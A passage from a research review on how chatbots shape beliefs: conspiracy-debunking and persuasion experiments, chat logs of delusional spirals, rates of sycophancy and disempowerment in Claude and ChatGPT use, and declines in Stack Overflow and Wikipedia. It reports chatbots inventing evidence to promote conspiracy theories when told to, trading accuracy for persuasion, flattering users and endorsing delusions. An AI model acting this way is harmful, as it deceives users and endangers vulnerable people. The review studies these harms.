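The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the original effect, so tone and framing may have smaller effects that it missed. Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may also matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covers 1,500 conversations on political issues, reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to.

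In a second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message addressing the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading a good answer to one's own argument, rather than from back-and-forth discussion.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, it worked better when people believed this, with a drop of 13.8 points relative to the comparison group. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. In the American experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with low trust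 still moved by about 11 points.

### More claims, less accuracy

Supplying facts was also the most effective approach in a much larger study of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue for assigned positions on 707 issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers told the models to use one of eight approaches, including storytelling and moral appeals. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

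Tailoring the argument to personal information about the user added less than a point to the persuasive effect, while training mattered more. In one training method, a second AI model predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would shift the user's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models. Across approaches, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

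But the settings that made AI models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations under those settings contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

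When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. They more likely appeared because a model pushed to make more and more claims runs short of good ones. The changes in political opinion also faded more than the drop in conspiracy beliefs, with only about 40% of the shift remaining after a month.

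Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might out-argue even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI does persuade better than experts. Chatbots may also be making more claims per message. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times as many as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, probably because it used a newer AI model.

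### The same method can install a false belief

One American study participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After a conversation in which GPT-4o argued for the theory using invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. The researchers then revealed the deception and had GPT-4o correct the false claims, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

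*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 people in total, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against, and hearing them raised people's trust in AI slightly more.

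A chatbot's false claims can mislead users as effectively as its true ones inform them, because users usually can't check claims during a conversation. Someone who reads that a government agency measured a certain temperature in the burning World Trade Center may reason well about what that implies and still be misled if the measurement was invented. Her accuracy depends on how truthful and how selective the chatbot is.

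The truth did have some advantages. Debunking shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for a theory shifted 7% that far. Correcting the false claims also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

Instructing the AI model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11 points. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, like the simulated chatbot that reported only true facts about vaccines.

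Developers' choices strongly affect whether a model will promote conspiracy theories when told to. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models that instruction and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, lowering belief by 14 points.

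### Better conclusions or better judgement

People who learn to weigh evidence better should also judge new claims better. In the first 2024 experiment, the debunking group's belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points, although each conversation had dealt with only one theory. That is a small change, and lower belief in conspiracy theories doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because someone who dismissed them all would also reject real conspiracies such as Watergate.

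*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with a version of Google's Gemini. Their belief fell by about 7 points relative to people who discussed cats and dogs. The conversation also reduced belief by about 6 points more than a list of 15 verified facts did. The researchers later asked the same people about a different event.

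Two months after the first conversation, police arrested a man for a second attempt on Trump's life. The debunking group had about half the odds of the other groups of thinking the truth about it would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk study, the researchers ran a preregistered analysis of responses to an attack on a church in Michigan. This time the debunking group was no less likely to suspect a conspiracy. Its belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the study.

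The content of the conversations may explain the difference. Almost nothing was known about the first gunman, so the chatbot used fewer factual arguments than in debates about older theories. It more often recommended patience and reliable sources, and asked what evidence would support the user's suspicion. That advice also applies to other events, unlike facts about Kirk's killer. This is only a guess, since the two follow-ups also used different questions about different events.

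Other evidence suggests that people aren't learning a skill. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI model argue *for* a conspiracy theory, people also became more inclined to believe theories they hadn't discussed. Such spillover could simply reflect a change in how plausible people find conspiracies in general.

In most of these experiments, people responded to reasons but took the facts behind them on trust. That is better than ignoring evidence, and it served them well because the chatbot was mostly right. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that accepting good answers uncritically still matters, because people may carry the habit over to settings where the answers are worse. In the Kirk study, for example, the chatbot wrongly claimed in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

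### Writing statements for a divided group

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a social or political question. The system drafted a statement for the whole group to endorse, then revised it after the members criticised it.

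Participants preferred the AI's statements to ones by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. The researchers found that the AI's statements gave prominent space to dissenters instead of just summarizing the majority view.

Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval. That goal is sensible for finding words that everyone can accept, but this kind of reward can also make a chatbot flatter a single user. People can all approve of a statement that is wrong, and their views may move closer together only because they settled for the system's wording.

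*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. This objection has some force if citizens' assemblies are meant to teach people to listen to opponents as well as to produce a text. Participants do get useful practice from giving an opinion and criticising a draft, but approval and agreement can't show whether they argue better the next time, without the mediator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few researchers have tested how well such systems work.

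### Who would choose to be corrected

Participants in the conspiracy experiments signed up for a survey without knowing its subject, so they had not sought out a chatbot that would contradict them. Most stayed once they learned the subject, but in the Trump study, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, compared with three in the conversation about pets, which had half as many participants. Costello, Rabb and colleagues call getting people to talk to an AI about conspiracies a substantial challenge. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a study.

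If few believers talked to these chatbots, the overall effect would be small. For example, if one believer in fifty had a conversation that lowered her belief by 12 points, the average across all fifty would fall by about a quarter of a point. Those who would benefit most may also be the least likely to volunteer, since users tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them.

People already ask ordinary chatbots about many subjects, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that this can improve accuracy even when the chatbot hasn't been instructed to debunk anything. But a chatbot may also help a believer defend a theory if she asks it to.

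Fact-checking on social media could reach people who would never seek out a debunking chatbot, because the correction appears beside the claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research titled "Grok, is this true?" on people who used chatbots on X during Portugal's 2025 elections. AI models can be quite good at checking claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy ratings from a version of GPT-4o that could search the web and those from professional fact-checkers. Breaking stories are harder to check, as the mistake about Kirk shows, and readers won't necessarily believe accurate ratings.

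Corrections may also affect what people post. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their chosen theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to publish one against it rose by 22. Chatbots that argued for the theory never produced a statistically significant rise in supportive posts, even when they strongly increased private belief. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Nobody published these posts, so the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

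## Records of real conversations

Chat logs, the saved records of ordinary use, show what people ask when they want an answer for themselves, and some cover months of conversation. In experiments, by contrast, people usually talk to a chatbot for a few minutes about a subject a researcher chose. Logs also record rare disasters that no researcher could ethically try to cause.

Conversation logs have no comparison group. The users were not randomly assigned to an agreeable chatbot, so someone who talks to one every night might have developed problems anyway. Logs also capture only what users typed, which rarely shows whether they believed it or had changed their minds by the next morning.

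### Delusions in 19 people's logs

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that a person and a chatbot can fall into a similar cycle, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. It closely resembles the delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but a real chatbot also processes the user's earlier messages before each reply, so its answers can increasingly fit her suspicions. Dohnány and colleagues add that a real user may grow attached to the chatbot and see less of the people who would have disagreed with her.

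They tested the idea with 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o mini played a user with varying levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows how AI models adapt to each other, but not how people respond. Two of the researchers also report seeing similar patterns in patients at their British clinics.

The rival explanation is that delusions draw their content from whatever technology is around. Psychiatric writing from 1919 describes the delusion of an "influencing machine" connected to the patient's bed by invisible wires, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. On this view, a chatbot gives a delusion its subject but doesn't make it worse.

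*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that bears on both explanations. The researchers obtained the logs of 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. Where they could identify the AI model, it was usually GPT-4o. Some of the 19 had answered a survey seeking people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and others came through journalists or a support group called the Human Line Project. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so these records can't show how often ordinary users become delusional.

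About half of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user claimed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet. Another became convinced that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated some of the cases, and their reporting matched the events in the logs.

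The chatbots gave these users a lot of encouragement, attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that turns into intellectual property worth billions. The logs also fit the claim about attachment. Conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. This may be because users who were already absorbed were more likely to write such messages.

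### Who influences whom

Mehta and colleagues used the same people's logs to test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all. An AI model labelled each of 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion, as 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did. The researchers then built a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades. After $k$ further messages from the person or chatbot being influenced, it adds

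$$\beta e^{-\lambda k}$$

to the log-odds that the next one is delusional. Here $\beta$ is the initial strength of the influence and $\lambda$ is how fast it fades. The effects of successive messages add up.

| Influence | Initial strength ($\beta$) | Half-life, in messages | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
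| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A version of the model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs far worse. The test statistic was 2,988, and anything above about 8 would have been significant. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. Chatbots' effect on users was weaker and lasted longer, though half the effect of a single chatbot message was gone before the user's second message after it. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longest.

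Given that finding, Mehta and colleagues recommend checking whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, in addition to developers' usual check of whether it avoids endorsing one.

The evidence for two-way influence is good but not conclusive, because it depends on timing. If a user returns to her theory after a quiet spell, both sides' messages may become delusional because the subject has changed. The labels could also create some of the pattern. The AI model that assigned them received the three preceding messages as context, so it may have been more likely to label a user's message delusional when the chatbot's last one was. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not, according to most human raters. The researchers also did not examine what happened when a chatbot corrected a user, which matters at least as much for deciding what chatbots should do.

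### How common such conversations are

The largest study of ordinary users is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Because logs seldom show a person's values, the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects.

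| What the conversation could distort | Severe form | Severe cases | Moderate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |

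The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common use of Claude.

When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already thought, and rarely by making something up. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, which Claude could know only from the user's account. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. In conversations about moral judgements and decisions, users came back repeatedly to ask whether they were in the wrong or what to write next, but their requests usually didn't become more extreme.

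In some conversations, harm seemed to have already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Most of them still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, and some said that the message didn't sound like them.

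These figures are uncertain because another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate can greatly inflate their count. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the reported cases of severe reality distortion. Some mistakes were obvious, such as including users who had told Claude to call *them* master in a category meant for users who treated Claude as their master.

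The study could also have missed cases. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a belief that grew over several weeks. Someone who regretted following Claude's advice might never have returned to say so.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users rather than conversations. It estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so those rates would mean about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. They also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since people have psychotic episodes without chatbots.

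Milder problems are much more common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An AI classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude (18% compared with 9%). This is consistent with the first half of a feedback loop, in which users' resistance changes Claude's answers. In the second half, those answers would change users' minds, but Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether this happened.

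In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. This is mildly reassuring, and the true share is probably higher, because people don't tell a chatbot about everyone they have spoken to.

### What users approve of, and whether the problem is growing

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. Users who seemed to have acted against their values gave lower ratings than average, but those who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave higher ones. This is a serious weakness in using ratings as a warning system, because people who can complain about a message they regret sending don't know to complain about a false belief they still hold.

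Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own training signal also favoured such conversations. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that a standard reward model scored highest. This barely changed the proportion of disempowering answers and did not reduce it. The reward model was trained to score answers on honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of the users' preference for agreement.

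The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

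The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but was too gradual for the release alone to explain. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, so a more flattering Claude is an unlikely explanation. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have pressed the button to report one, and troubling conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, so they are weak evidence that chatbots are doing more harm than before.

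### Whether new AI models narrow what people write about

Lock-in would work through retraining, so it would be slower than feedback within a conversation. Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of it in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, through a website that mirrored ChatGPT. They predicted that the concepts in users' messages would become less varied over time, and that this decline would speed up whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model.

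To measure variety, they had an AI model list the concepts in each conversation. Software then sorted about 5.4 million concepts into a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad subjects near the trunk. Two kinds of prayer share a small branch of this tree, while prayer and tax policy meet only on a large one. If $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number on the smallest branch containing both $u$ and $v$, the diversity of a set of messages is

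$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathrm{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where the average, $\mathrm{E}$, is over random pairs of concepts from the messages. The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

The formula is very sensitive to repetition. If 99% of pairs were completely unrelated and 1% were identical, the score would be only about 0.3, so a single popular topic could lower it a lot. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected to morality, politics or religion, where lock-in would be most worrying.

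To test the effect of new versions, the researchers used a regression kink design, which looks for a bend in a trend. They fitted one curve to the period before a switch and another to the period after it, then compared the slopes where the two met. If diversity had been falling by one point a month and began falling by three on the day of the switch, the new version would probably be the cause, because most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, wouldn't bend the trend on that day.

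The diversity of value-related concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Across all subjects, concept diversity fell for both models. Other measures of diversity also tended to fall for GPT-4, while for GPT-3.5 some rose and others fell.

The version changes gave more consistent results. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three changes with enough data. The evidence was strong for one GPT-4 change and one GPT-3.5 change. For the other GPT-3.5 change, only two of the six measures showed a significant downward turn, and one turned upward.

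The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the bends didn't come merely from different people joining the site. They estimated how each additional version change affected the diversity of a user's messages, allowing for the date, language and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. Those two were for how evenly a user's messages were spread across topics and how little the topics of different conversations overlapped. The estimate for the main measure narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.07$), and another was indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.98$). Because the measures use overlapping data, the six negative estimates are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

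Several things besides a feedback loop could have bent the trends:

- A new version may be better at certain jobs, so people bring it more of those jobs and fewer of others.
- Users may have moved some kinds of work between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-4 records also have a four-month gap.
- A news event or a change to the website could have fallen close to a switch.
- Some of the traffic came from automated programs. The researchers removed 97,809 suspicious conversations, but the results were stronger with those included, so any that slipped through may have contributed.

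Competitors' releases are a less likely cause, because they didn't coincide with the dates the site switched versions. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

Even if the new versions caused the drops, the study measured what people wrote about, not what they believed. Someone who asks for the best arguments on both sides of abortion uses many of the same concepts as someone who asks for only one side. The researchers also assumed that each new version had learned from more recent human data, but they could not see OpenAI's training data. An update could have changed users' behaviour even if it had learned nothing from them.

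### Has anyone observed a closed loop outside the laboratory?

| | Where the loop would run | Scale | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Between a user and a chatbot, within conversations | 19 people, all chosen because of delusions | Proof that the chatbot's messages caused the user's |
| Sharma and colleagues | Between a user and a chatbot, within conversations | About 7,200 of 1.5 million conversations | What users would have believed without the chatbot |
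| Qiu and colleagues | Between users and successive AI models | 167,062 users | Users' beliefs, and what the new AI models learned from them |

Users and AI systems probably do influence each other within conversations. The delusion logs provide the best evidence of this, and the Claude study suggests that ordinary users have similar exchanges. It found moderate or severe potential for reality distortion in about one conversation in 200, and most of those escalated. That would mean more than one conversation in 400 escalates, though some users would have come to the same beliefs without the AI.

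Nobody has observed a complete feedback loop through retraining. WildChat is consistent with one, but two of the loop's links are assumptions. In the clearest example from these records of users' conversations changing a later AI model, the company used the conversations to correct a fault instead of amplifying it. After Anthropic found that pushback made Claude more sycophantic about relationships, it identified how people pushed back and built training scenarios from those patterns. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed about half as much sycophancy on relationship questions as Opus 4.6, in tests where it had to continue conversations that earlier versions had handled badly. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

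AI companies could test the full loop more directly because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, they can run long randomised experiments on their own users. A company might give a new version to a random half of its users several months before the rest, and survey both groups about their beliefs before and after. If it also recorded which conversations went into training, it could check whether any shift in the first group's opinions reappeared in the next AI model. Outside researchers have fewer options, but they could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that changes a chatbot's replies at random.

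## Changes in public writing and shared knowledge

A programmer who asks a chatbot why her code crashes gets an answer that only she can see. If she asks on the public forum Stack Overflow, other people can vote on the answers, dispute them, or add two years later that the fix no longer works. When people move from the forum to the chatbot, everyone else has fewer questions and answers to read and check. This shift is visible in the forum's public record, even though the chats themselves are private.

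### The decline of Stack Overflow

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) takes these counts from the site's own database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. Many users blamed its moderators, who often closed beginners' questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* mentions a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation.

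*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) isolates ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time, and two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT. For example, if posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 7% on the other sites, Stack Overflow would have about 75% (0.70/0.93) of the posts it would have had if it had declined at the same rate as the others.

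The relative drop was about 25% by the end of April 2023 and averaged 15% over the first six months. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months, after years of falling by about 7,000 a year. Questions alone fell by an estimated 10%, though the evidence for this was weaker, so answers probably fell faster than questions at first.

The researchers call 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. But only one site in the comparison was fully exposed to ChatGPT, so anything else that affected that site that winter, such as layoffs at American technology companies, could have contributed to the decline. Posts about widely used programming languages fell most, which fits the ChatGPT explanation better, since ChatGPT had more text about those languages to learn from.

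No similar comparison is possible for later years, because AI models became good at mathematics and easier to use in Russia and China. AI is very likely the main cause of the fall from 109,120 questions to 969, but nobody has measured exactly how much of the fall it caused. People also have less reason to ask questions on a site that has lost its experts, so the earlier decline may have caused some of the later decline.

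### Whether only routine questions disappeared

Early data gave little support to the common argument that the lost questions were mostly routine ones that a chatbot can answer just as well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received, and both beginners and experts who had posted before cut back. But votes are a crude measure of difficulty, and later studies that looked at the questions themselves found a clear shift.

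Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model rate 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The true shift may be smaller. To check the AI model's ratings, four people rated 324 questions, but the researchers kept only the 124 on which all four agreed. The complexity of the code in questions across 13 programming languages also rose only 4.9% above its earlier trend.

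Even so, the number of advanced questions can fall while their share rises, when the total shrinks enough. If Python's shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Some of that drop would have happened anyway because the site was already declining. Han and colleagues estimate that questions about 30 languages were 80% below their earlier trend by late 2025. On that basis, advanced questions were roughly 28% below trend and basic ones about 96% below.

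Neha Sharma and Simin Li counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, questions on existing topics fell by about 10,700 a month after ChatGPT's release, while novel ones rose by about 1,700, offsetting about a sixth of the decline. Those figures describe 2023, and the whole site now receives fewer than 1,700 questions a month.

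The decline in public questions began with easy ones, but that isn't very reassuring, because people now ask fewer hard questions in public too. Easy questions were also useful, because beginners learned by reading them, and each new programming tool raises easy questions that nobody has answered in public yet.

Who writes the answers may also have changed. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that users who had mostly asked questions began to answer more after ChatGPT's release. Their answers became more like GPT-3.5's, and the people asking accepted a smaller share of them. Established answerers wrote less, but the people asking accepted more of what they wrote.

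Some of this may be an artefact of sorting users by their activity in the year before the release, since someone who happens to ask a lot one year will tend to ask a more typical number of questions the next. That can't easily explain why the answers came to resemble GPT-3.5's. If the askers were good judges, the site was still separating good answers from bad ones, which a private chat doesn't do.

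In a post that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes, Stack Overflow argues that reports of its death confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. This is a fair point about its archive of some 24 million questions, but an archive can't cover software that doesn't exist yet. The company has also launched a site where AI agents share solutions and check each other's. If the site works, AI could replace some of the lost contributions.

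Some programmers still check AI answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited it more to check the sources of AI answers, down from a higher share a year earlier.

### Wikipedia has lost readers, but perhaps not writers

Acemoglu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as signs that AI is already harming collective knowledge, but the evidence about Wikipedia is much weaker.

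*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,206 popular Wikipedia articles created since January 2020 with articles GPT-3.5 wrote under the same titles, and measures how similar each pair is. If people were using ChatGPT in place of Wikipedia, use should have fallen most for the articles ChatGPT could imitate best.

In their first six months, the similar articles received about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the trend in the dissimilar ones. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The gap opened mostly because people viewed and edited the dissimilar articles more, while activity on the similar ones hardly changed.

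It is hard to conclude from this six-month comparison that ChatGPT took readers away. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and nearly all the articles compared appeared after that. For many of them, the training data would have contained little about the subject, so a high similarity score might only mean that the article followed a predictable pattern. More of the dissimilar articles may have been about surprising recent events, which could have drawn more readers for reasons unrelated to AI.

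*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared activity on 12 language editions of Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release and found significantly lower page views only in the Swedish edition.

More recent figures do show falling readership at Wikipedia. Pew Research Center reports that human page views were down by about 8% in 2025 compared with a year earlier. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the Wikimedia Foundation reached that figure after discovering that some apparent readers were bots built to avoid detection. The foundation blames AI search and social media for the decline. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, cites an outside estimate that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its writer thinks AI sped up a decline that began because younger people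 scroll instead of reading articles.

AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, account for some of Wikipedia's lost traffic. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, describes a University of Washington paper estimating that they reduce Wikipedia's visits from search engines by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. PPC Land describes an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% where they appeared, while users rated their experience no better. Clicking through to a page is the simplest way to check a summary, so the experiment is fairly direct evidence that a design choice can reduce checking, at least while the feature is on the screen.

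It isn't clear that having fewer readers will lead fewer people to write. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes mixed evidence on editors, with AI making it easier for newcomers to start but raising the standard their contributions must meet. People post questions on Stack Overflow to solve their own problems, so they don't post when a chatbot solves the problem first. The mathematical model of knowledge collapse also treats contributions as by-products of people's own problems. Wikipedia's editors mostly write for other reasons, which may be why the site has held up better than Stack Overflow.

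### Words that chatbots favour

People also use AI to draft or edit public writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts with the frequency expected from earlier years. They adapted this method from epidemiologists, who estimate an epidemic's death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

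Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, based on words that appeared more often than past trends predicted. "Delves", for example, appeared more than 25 times as often as expected. The words that became much more common in 2024 were mostly matters of style, unlike those that spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, which were mostly about the disease. To see how the method works, suppose past trends predict that 20% of abstracts will contain at least one word from a list, and 33% do. If AI caused the whole excess, it was used on at least 13% of abstracts, and probably more, because some AI-edited abstracts contain none of the listed words.

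That doesn't show any change in the authors themselves, who may only have had a chatbot fix their English. Speech is better evidence. According to *Role Reversals* in Communications of the ACM, Yakura and colleagues analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that speakers began using more of the words ChatGPT favours, even on religious podcasts. Some speakers might have been reading scripts that AI had helped write. But in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted podcasts about science and technology, and no consistent change in the words' synonyms.

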